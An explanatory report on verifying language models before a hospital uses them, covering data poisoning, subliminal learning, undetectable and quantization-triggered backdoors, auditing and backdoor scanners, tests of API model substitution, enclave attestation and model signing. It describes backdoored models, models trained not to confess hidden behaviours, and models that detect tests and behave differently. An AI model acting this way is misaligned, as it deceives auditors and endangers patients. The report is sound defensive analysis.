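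The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is how the lab made discharge-model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks, so a reader could not have detected the attack from the scores on a model card.

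The study doesn't establish 250 as a general threshold. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test anything like changing a drug dose for certain patients. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. The study does show that, at least up to 13 billion weights, more clean data doesn't dilute the poison in the way people had assumed.

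A signed provenance statement wouldn't reveal this kind of attack, since it would accurately list a dataset that already contained the poison. But once somebody finds the poisoned documents, the lab can use these statements to look up which of its models trained on them.

### Subliminal learning

A lab that read all its data might notice 250 documents of gibberish, but reading would probably not help with what Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", which started as the same model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now tended to choose the teacher's. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B,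 an open model with seven billion weights. Cloud and colleagues also tested code and written reasoning as training data, and misaligned behaviour as the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher and five training runs for each trait. They also tried politicians and actors. The largest effects were dramatic. A Qwen student trained on ordinary number lists named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and one trained on lists from a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so someone certifying the dataset would have had little to go on.

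But the effect was uneven. Chess moves transmitted traits less strongly than numbers did. Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. When the teacher favoured dogs, elephants or tigers, Qwen students became less likely to name that animal.

Other work has found more limits on this danger. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when training changes all of a model's weights instead of adding a LoRA adapter. The effect also usually depends on the model having the same standing instructions in training and in use. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its default instructions and 12.9% with none, compared with 8.9% before training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), traits did not pass between different families of models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo teacher named dogs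 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training.

It isn't clear whether discharge-model would be at risk. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* seems to show transfer for some animals in the 8-billion-weight version. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new tasks it tried with Qwen2.5-7B, and reports that its method can identify and block the transfer without harming the model's performance.

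The finding matters because developers increasingly use models to write training data for other models, including later versions of the same one. A provenance statement should therefore name the model that generated any synthetic data. The hospital could then check whether the teacher and student share a base model, which it couldn't learn from a hash of the data.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

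A dishonest publisher has more options than an outsider who can only plant documents. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds the promised accuracy. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

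Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors can be undetectable. In their definition, no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. They have separate results for a bank that can only send the model inputs and for one that has the weights:

| | Bank can only send inputs | Bank has the weights and training data |
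|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds: random Fourier features, and networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge digital signatures | Certain problems are hard to solve: one related to lattices for the first kind, and one called planted clique for the second |
| What the bank can't do | Find even one input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell the backdoored model from a clean one |

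The backdoor in the middle column relies on a digital signature scheme, so the mathematics that protects model.sig can also protect a backdoor.

The last column matters more to a hospital that has downloaded a model. In that construction, the firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. A signed list of the data, code and settings would be accurate, but the model would still have a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that the firm could prove it drew them fairly. Training like Open-1B's, where every random number follows from one starting value, would probably give a dishonest firm much less opportunity to tamper.

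A defender can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because an attacker can make signature-based backdoors that survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change an input.

These theorems are about classifiers that sort inputs into two groups, and the models in the last column are far simpler than Llama. The theorems don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that it is possible to hide one this well in a language model whose weights are public.

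Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common route can't lead to this kind of secrecy. His argument covers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples:

1. The attacker chooses a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and labels some examples by that rule.
2. Training on those examples produces a model that follows the rule.
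3. The training procedure is therefore itself a way to learn the rule from that many examples.
4. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install in this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together when the models could learn the secret, but both stayed at chance when the secret was cryptographically hard.

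Step 4 is difficult because the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and a hospital that has just downloaded a model has none. People usually get them by successfully probing the model or by investigating after an incident. The proof also doesn't cover publishers who write a backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers, so it offers more reassurance about outsiders who poison an honest lab's data than about a dishonest lab.

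### Models that misbehave only after quantization

A dishonest publisher can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) demonstrated this with three popular language models and nine GGUF formats. It reports differences between the full-precision and quantized versions of 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests.

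Rebuilding the file doesn't help, because the person who quantizes the model can be honest. Liu and Tsai write that rebuilding gives the verifier "nothing" against this attack. The hospital would produce the same bad file if it quantized the model itself. Even a thorough audit of the lab's 16-bit model could miss the problem.

Fortunately, the defence is simple. The hospital should run its tests on the 4-bit file that the doctors will use.

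### Searching for hidden behaviour

With the files on its own server, the hospital can run as many tests as it likes without the publisher knowing what they are. It can also record the values the model computes as it runs, and compare the weights with those of an earlier version. To measure how much these methods find, researchers have planted behaviours in models and then searched for them.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, ran the broadest of these tests in *AuditBench*. They gave versions of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and then trained the models in two ways not to confess, which made 56 models. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.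 A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many text openings, which the suspect model then completed. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat the ordinary chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points.

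One tool altered the model's internal values to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions of bad behaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

A hospital's task is harder in one respect, because the agent knew there was something to find and a hospital would not. An agent told to make ten guesses about a clean model would presumably still make ten. However, the original agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's strongest models might do better. Human teams have had mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden objective, and another in which teams that could only question the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

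### Scanners for backdoors

Behaviour that appears only on a trigger is harder to find by talking to the model, so several groups have built scanners for it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The searcher has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. One method they tried puts each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appears. The other searches for a trigger using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output.

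Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, is designed to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the idea behind it on a different backdoor, one about Harry Potter. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts to see whether anything odd appears.

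Two other scanners examine the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made in a suspect model with those in clean ones. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) examines the weights but also searches for triggers and checks the outputs.

| Source | What the method found | Failures and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
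| Hughes and colleagues, list of tokens | The trigger, wherever the backdoor worked | The researchers had put the trigger on the list |
| Hughes and colleagues, gradient search | No planted triggers | It found phrases that get round a model's refusals in general |
| *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, on Microsoft's scanner | A working trigger in most of six models with an insecure-code backdoor | It missed the rest |
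| *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, free sampling | One text out of 512 with a link to the backdoor | That text would not have set off the backdoor |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | Nothing in one of six models; 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Every backdoor tested | 2 of 6 clean models flagged, until a correction removed both |
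| Tanveer | 4 of 5 backdoored models | The fifth and all 17 clean models came out as "suspicious" |

Testing each token on the list works well for a one-word trigger that is on it, but takes 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million runs of the model. For a trigger of two tokens in a particular order, the same list gives 576 million pairs and requires about 86 billion runs, and real triggers can be longer. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that some poisoned models became unusually easy to talk out of their refusals in general, which could alert an auditor who never finds the trigger.

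The feedback method's overall false-alarm rate was low, but both false alarms came from one model, Llama 3.2. The clean version of that model set off the alarm in 2 of 193 rounds and the backdoored version in 1 of 190, so an alarm would not have helped the hospital determine which version it had.

Comparing weights gave false alarms for the two clean models because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The correction allows for this, but the hospital still needs clean models to compare with, and it can't be sure that it has any. The method's results were also less clear-cut outside the model family used to develop it. For Qwen, its threshold was based on a single clean model.

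Tanveer's scanner never labelled a clean model "backdoored", so that verdict would be worth acting on. But none of the 22 models got a result milder than "suspicious", and 17 of the 18 models with that label were clean. Tanveer also used these models to develop the scanner, which usually makes results look better than they would on new ones.

False alarms become a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models on a hub has a backdoor, and that a scanner finds 80% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. For every 1,000 models, it will flag about 10 clean ones and, on average, 0.8 backdoored ones, so only about 1 in 13 alarms would be real. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, but for most people who download popular models it is probably much closer to 1 in 1,000 than to Tanveer's 5 in 22.

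Looking inside the model works much better once the checker knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after certain phrases. Patterns in the models' internal values separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. However, disabling a pattern that detected the trigger didn't always stop the behaviour.

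A detector that monitors a model's internal values can also show that a backdoor is about to act, even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites scores above 0.99 for such detection, on the same scale from guessing to perfect, in models that researchers had deliberately backdoored for testing. A hospital could use such a detector as an alarm while the model runs. The detector might fail with another family of models, or if the attacker had trained the backdoor to evade it.

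### What a passed test covers

The hospital's most useful test is on its own letters, because they resemble what the model will see at work. Suppose staff check the model's summaries of 1,000 randomly chosen letters and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

The hospital can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors on similar letters is below about 0.3%. If it handles 40,000 letters a year, that still allows for up to about 120 serious errors.

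This calculation works for ordinary flaws, which turn up at random, but not for a backdoor, because the attacker decides when the trigger appears. If none of the 1,000 letters contains the trigger, the test gives no information about how the model behaves when one does. Some of the models in *ToxScreen* misbehave when the prompt gives the year as 2027 but behave normally when it gives 2026. A hospital that tested such a model with today's date in the prompts would see nothing wrong until January 2027.

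The settings used in a test matter as much as the letters. The wolf experiment shows how much a model's answers can depend on its standing instructions, and *Mind the Gap* shows the same for quantization. A different chat template or adapter can also change the answers. One of the models in *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, so a tester who never claimed to work there wouldn't see the behaviour. The hospital should test with the settings it will use and repeat the test when it changes them.

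Published scores may also be unreliable because, as Aguirre and Millet warn, a developer can train a model on the test questions, or design it to do well on particular tests and act differently in use. Hospitals have some protection against this because their letters are confidential, so a developer can't easily train on them. A model may also detect a test and behave differently than it would in use.

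### How much signing helps

Supporters of model signing can reply that this testing would be worth little without it. The hospital's results apply to one set of files, and only the hashes will show whether somebody has replaced or altered them since the test. Hashes also let hospitals share the work. If Lausanne published its scores with the root hash of each model, a hospital in Magdeburg could confirm that it had the same files and concentrate its testing on what differed in its own letters and settings.

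This part of the reply is convincing, although it depends more on the hash than on the signature. A hospital that records a hash when it tests a model can detect later changes even if nobody signed the model.

The signature attaches the producer's name to the file. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing lets careful producers build a reputation. This should work fairly well for a large lab that wants hospitals to keep using its models, but it works less well for a week-old account, since its owner can abandon it and open another.

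A signature can protect a lab from blame for a copy that somebody else altered, but the coalition goes too far when it writes that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If the hospital's copy matches the signature and harms a patient, the signature is evidence that the lab released exactly that model, which seems more likely to hurt the lab's defence than help it.

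A signature also can't settle whether the lab was dishonest. If somebody finds a backdoor in discharge-model, the lab can say that an outsider must have poisoned its data, and the signature is consistent with that. A signed manifest of the training data would make the claim easier to test. Investigators who obtained the data could confirm that it matched the manifest and then search it for poisoned documents. Finding some would make the lab's account more believable, though the lab could have planted them itself. If they found none, the account would be less believable, but they couldn't be sure that the data was harmless, given the work on subliminal learning.

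## Checking a model that is offered only as a service

Some open models are too large for most hospitals to run. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs at least 16 GPUs, according to the deployment guide cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals that want such a model usually pay a provider for access through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns an answer. The provider keeps the model's files, so the hospital cannot hash them.

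The service's TLS certificate identifies the server, but not the model behind it. Responses usually include a model name, but the company running the service supplies that name itself.

A company that sells access to a model may have reasons to run a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists two: smaller models and quantized copies cost less to run, and the company may reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In the paper's tests, models often named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of direct questions about size or quantization got a reliable answer. A hidden instruction to claim to be Llama fooled the check in most cases.

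### Comparing answers with a reference copy

If the weights are public, an auditor can download them, check the signature, run the model and compare its answers with the service's. Checking for identical text can fail even when both sides run the same model with randomness switched off. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models and 100 questions, and the services' answers never exactly matched their own. They attribute this to differences in serving software and in how GPUs do the arithmetic.

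Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead ask whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. Their main test works like this:

1. The auditor picks 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short piece of Wikipedia text.
2. It collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they agree.
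4. It checks whether answers from the same source agree more than answers from different sources.
5. It shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and repeats the calculation, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

The statistic in step 4 is called the maximum mean discrepancy:

distance = (average agreement within the reference set) + (average agreement within the service's set) − 2 × (average agreement between the sets)

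Suppose the reference copy answers "cat" and "car", and the service answers "cot" and "cut":

```
within reference:  cat/car agree in 2 places
within service:    cot/cut agree in 2 places
between sets:      cat/cot 2, cat/cut 2, car/cot 1, car/cut 1
                   average 1.5

distance = 2 + 2 - 2 × 1.5 = 1
```

The other two ways to split these four words into pairs both give −0.5, so the real split has the largest distance. But that would happen by chance one time in three, which is too often to count as evidence, so the test needs a few hundred answers.

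In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of flagging a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps within the Llama family.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as genuine, and failed a service only if at least half of ten repeated tests flagged it. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Services from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the paper discloses this and adds that no tested company heard of the work before publication.

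These results are two years old, so they aren't a good guide to choosing a company today. They also don't show why a service differed. It could have used a quantized copy or implemented a setting incorrectly.

### Six services for DeepSeek

Wu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, ran a newer audit in August 2026. They sent the same 12 pieces of text to each service many times, asked for one token each time, and counted how often each token came back. They compared the counts with the probabilities reported by DeepSeek's official service. A second sample from the official service passed this check, but the counts from all six third-party services differed from the official probabilities.

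The audit used DeepSeek's own service as its reference rather than a downloaded copy, so it assumes that DeepSeek runs the model it advertises. Tencent also competes in cloud services with several of the companies it tested. The size of a service's difference from the reference had little relation to its score on a set of hard science questions, so a different service isn't necessarily a worse one. Wu and colleagues note that text alone can't prove which part of a service changed or whether the change was intentional.

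### Moonshot's comparison for Kimi K2

In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI complained that Kimi K2's performance varied across the companies offering it and that users had no easy way to check. Moonshot's public test concentrates on tool calls, in which a model requests an action from another program, such as looking up a lab result. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test replays Moonshot's prompts on the service being checked and compares its tool calls, including whether it makes one at all, with those of the official service.

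SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, a third party's summary, puts the number of requests at 4,000. A service can run the right weights and still match the official service poorly, so a poor match doesn't prove that it is running a cheaper model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the published Kimi K2 files on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and got 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service.

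Most of the failures came from the chat template. vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt and rejected some valid calls because of how the model had numbered them. After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Part of the remaining gap came from the Enforcer, a component of Moonshot's service that stops the model from calling tools the user hasn't offered. A hospital with a perfect copy of the model's files still wouldn't have the Enforcer, because it isn't in the weights.

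Moonshot has since released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. Running all six takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of earlier complaints to wrong randomness settings. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard of other companies' results, but the announcement gives scores only for Moonshot's own service. Moonshot competes with the companies it would rank, so it would be better if somebody else ran it.

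### How many requests a test needs

A related method, which *DiFR* calls the Rank-based Uniformity Test (RUT), ranks each answer from the service among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR*'s own method is stricter and compares outputs token by token, but the auditor must know how the service makes its random choices. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one of the cheapest tests so far.

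| Test | Requests to the service | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 per test, with ten tests for a verdict | As many answers from a reference copy |
| RUT | 100 | About 10,000 answers from a local copy |
| Wu and colleagues, one-token test | 600 | Token probabilities from a trusted service |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | A local copy, sample answers from it under many settings, and two to eight minutes on a GPU |
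| Moonshot AI's tool-call test | 4,000 | Moonshot's own results |

Cost rarely prevents anyone from checking a model offered only as a service. Gao and colleagues put the price of an audit at under $1, and the 200 requests for *API-TAIL* cost less than $0.16.

### False alarms and missed substitutions

Honest companies run the same model in different ways, which changes its answers. They choose their own temperature (a setting for how random the answers are), discourage repeated words, or add standing instructions, often without documenting it. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged a small change of temperature in 8% of trials and a different model in 78%. But it also flagged the same model in 61% of trials when only its reasoning effort had changed, so a flag doesn't prove that a company substituted a different model.

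An auditor can raise the threshold until honest services pass, but the test may then detect few dishonest ones. *API-TAIL* reports that after such an adjustment, with 200 requests, RUT and a version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power to detect a service that sent 10% of requests to another model. If a hospital used such a service to summarise 40,000 letters a year, the wrong model would summarise 4,000 of them.

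*API-TAIL* tries to separate the two kinds of change. The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and calculates how unlikely the model was to produce it. A change of settings shifts these probabilities across the whole batch, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best fits all the answers. The auditor then counts the answers that are still very unlikely at that temperature, and flags the service if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

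With 200 requests, the method falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. In one of the other three, an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform was substituted for a newer one, and users kept the default settings. The method never detected 10% substitution in that case, and it detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. The researchers made these mixtures themselves, so the results don't indicate how common substitution is.

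Even 6.9% adds up. A hospital that tested the worst of those honest services every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year:

1 − (1 − 0.069)^12 ≈ 0.58

It should repeat a failed test and ask about the settings before it accuses anybody.

The services in these experiments weren't trying to cheat the tests, but a dishonest company could recognise a published set of prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The hospital could make this harder by testing with invented letters that resemble its ordinary ones. Cai and colleagues found another weakness in Gao and colleagues' test, which did no better than chance when an 8-bit copy supplied a fifth of the answers.

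### When the weights are secret

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only a fixed user interface and cannot control sampling or access internal logs. Its audit relies entirely on the reasoning summaries that such services display.

Resellers are a partial exception, because an auditor can compare them with the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to closed models without documenting where they get it, and directly tested 24 endpoints (separate access points) from three of them. It checked the answers for fingerprints, which are patterns typical of one model. According to the paper, a match is evidence of which model is answering, but not proof.

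An auditor can check the official service itself only by comparing today's answers with earlier ones. Some services return the probabilities of the tokens they choose, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these to detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the tokens. It searches for prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the weights can then change which one the model chooses. With these prompts, the test was about as accurate as methods that use probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

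Suppose a regulator inspects a lab's closed model in March and records the file's hash. A hospital starts monitoring the lab's service in April and finds no change by June. The service was probably stable over that period, but the hospital doesn't know whether it ever ran the file the regulator inspected. If the hospital had found a change, the cause might have been new weights or just a new standing instruction.

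The regulator could do better if the lab let it run the certified file and keep a few thousand answers. It could later compare these with the service's answers, as it would for an open model. But it would need vendor access to collect the first set, and the comparison would still provide only statistical evidence.

### Tying a service to a hash

To give users firmer evidence, the provider has to publish a hash of the weights and have the hardware attest that the running software accepts only files with that hash. A zero-knowledge proof for each answer could provide similar evidence, but it takes far more computing.

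Ordinary attestation doesn't show which weights a server is using, because the chip records the software present at start-up and the server loads the weights afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models running in enclaves, solves this by calculating a Merkle root over the weights and configuration in blocks of 4 KB. It puts the root in the enclave's start-up settings, so the chip's signed report includes it. Whenever the server reads a block from disk, the operating system checks the block against the root and rejects it if it doesn't match. Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to protect their system files.

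For an open model, the hospital can download the weights from Hugging Face, run Tinfoil's free packaging tool and compare the resulting root with the one in the report. The hospital also has to know which software is in the enclave, since a program could load the right weights and then not use them. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* describes public hashes for the firmware, the system image and the weights, with the expected measurements in a public log. According to Tinfoil's *Verification Types*, the hospital's program can check the evidence before sending any patient data, or an auditor can check it later.

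The checks on disk reads make loading a model about 80% slower on a fast disk, but they stop once the weights are in GPU memory. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and found that the enclave reduced throughput by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 at once. The slowdown was much larger in the earlier audit prototype, which had to run its model on an ordinary processor.

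Tinfoil says it has seen no other provider offer this guarantee, but Tinfoil is selling the service and its claim may be out of date. Customers still have to trust the chip makers, and the physical attacks on such hardware also apply. But the method covers every request, including those a dishonest company wouldn't expect an auditor to send.

The same method works for closed weights, but users learn less from the hash. They can confirm that the service uses the same files every day, but can't connect those files to anything outside the service unless somebody they trust has examined a model with that hash. Large labs have at least considered similar hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for running models in enclaves, but the purpose is to keep users' data and the weights secret. The paper describes a design rather than a service that customers can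 check.

### Which model an evaluation describes

Researchers who test open models through a service can at least describe what they tested. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) fixed the hosting company for each run of its DeepSeek and Qwen tests, used two companies per model, and tells readers to treat the results as applying to the model as served by that mix of companies. This is sensible because hosting can change the score. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, August 2025) reported surprising performance differences between companies hosting gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

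A report on a closed model usually identifies it by a name and a date. The lab could have given the evaluators a different version from the one it sells, or changed the service a week later, and readers have only the lab's word that it did neither.

If an evaluation ran inside an enclave, as in the earlier audit prototype, its report could include the hash of the tested weights. Tinfoil (2026) describes working with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on evaluations of this kind for frontier models. For a hospital to confirm that its letters go to the model in the report, the lab would also have to attest the same hash on its public service, with the same standing instructions and filters around the model.

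## Who signs, who verifies, and what the rules require

A hospital can check a model's signature only if the publisher signed the model, and few publishers seem to do so. NVIDIA is the clearest exception. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. Sigstore says NGC adopted signing in July 2025. NVIDIA may have started in March and announced it later, but only its own statement supports the earlier date.

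Signed models in NGC have a "Signed" badge, and the hospital can check them with the standard signing tool and NVIDIA's certificate. NVIDIA tells users to download that certificate from NGC, which also supplies the model and the signature. An intruder who controlled NGC could replace all three. The hospital can protect itself by saving the first copy of the certificate it downloads and comparing later copies with it.

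The badge is also easy to misread. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Because NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, the signature shows that NVIDIA released these files, but not that the weights are the ones Meta trained. To check that, the hospital would need Meta's own hashes, which would help only if NVIDIA hadn't converted the files.

### Kaggle and Hugging Face

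Model signing on Kaggle, Google's hub for datasets and models, doesn't seem to have moved far beyond a prototype. According to the *Changelog* for Kaggle's upload program, a version from 31 January 2025 began to sign models, but the next version, two weeks later, made signing optional because of a problem with another software package. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says the signature format is integrated into Kaggle, but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. Sigstore's October 2025 list of major adopters includes NGC but not Kaggle, although the list isn't presented as complete.

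In the prototype, the publisher uploads a model as usual, the software signs it in the background under the publisher's Kaggle account, and Kaggle displays its status. Because Kaggle also acts as the login service, an intruder who could issue its login tokens could sign as any publisher on the hub, although each signature would leave an entry in Sigstore's public log. The owner of a lookalike account such as EleuterAI would also get the same "signed" status, so OpenSSF overstates the protection when it writes that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta "or a spoofed account".

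Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits (changes to a model's folder) with GPG, an older signing program. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the publisher uploads a public key to their account, and the hub puts a "Verified" badge on commits signed with the matching private key. The signature covers the contents of the whole folder at the time of the commit. However, the next commit can be unsigned, and most people download the latest version.

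The hospital can't easily check the badge for itself. In a forum thread called *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's keys. The reply, apparently from the company, said the hub had no feature for finding them and no date for adding one. The hub's instructions still don't describe one. Unless the publisher posts its key somewhere else, the hospital has to trust that the hub's badge is correct. A publisher can offer more than the badge by uploading a model.sig file with the model.

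### The 2023 count

The only broad count of signatures on models is old. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Hugging Face with three registries (public download sites) for ordinary software. These are their figures for 2023:

| Registry | Contents | Policy on signing | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
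| Maven Central | Java packages | Mandatory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Containers | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Models | None stated | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, publishers made 2.02 million commits that year and signed about 1,240 of them. The hub marked 296 of those signatures as valid, or one for every 6,800 commits. Schorlemmer and colleagues couldn't find out why the others failed, because Hugging Face declined their request for the public keys.

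The count covers only models with at least five commits and leaves out those that require users to accept terms before downloading. Models with this requirement make up less than 1% of the models on the hub, but they include Meta's Llama, so the count misses at least one of the best-known publishers.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since the OMS format appeared in 2025. A new count would have to include model.sig files as well as signed commits. The share of signed models is probably higher now, since IBM and NVIDIA have started signing, but a few large publishers make little difference among millions of models.

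### What makes publishers sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind these figures. In March 2018 PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the share of signed packages fell. In September 2019 Docker Hub began to show more about where each container came from, and signing rose a few months later. News of attacks had no such effect. An intrusion at Docker Hub in April 2019 forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, but signing there hardly changed. The SolarWinds attack did not lead to a noticeable rise on any of the registries either.

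They conclude that a registry's own policy is the main influence. They compared only a few sites, one of which required signatures, and did not run a controlled experiment. However, the gap between 97% and 1% is so large that it's hard to think of a better explanation.

Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that, on the three registries where signing was voluntary, a package that had been signed once was about 40 times as likely as an average package to have a signature on a later release. They take this to mean that the first signature is the hard part, but it could also mean that careful people sign everything and others sign nothing. In that case, helping people with their first signature would achieve less.

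Requiring signatures doesn't by itself make them valid. Maven requires them, but more than a quarter of its signatures were invalid in 2023, nearly always because of a problem with the key. Some developers kept signing with expired keys. Docker Hub's tool produced only valid signatures, but hardly anybody used it. A model hub could require signatures and reject any upload whose signature is invalid.

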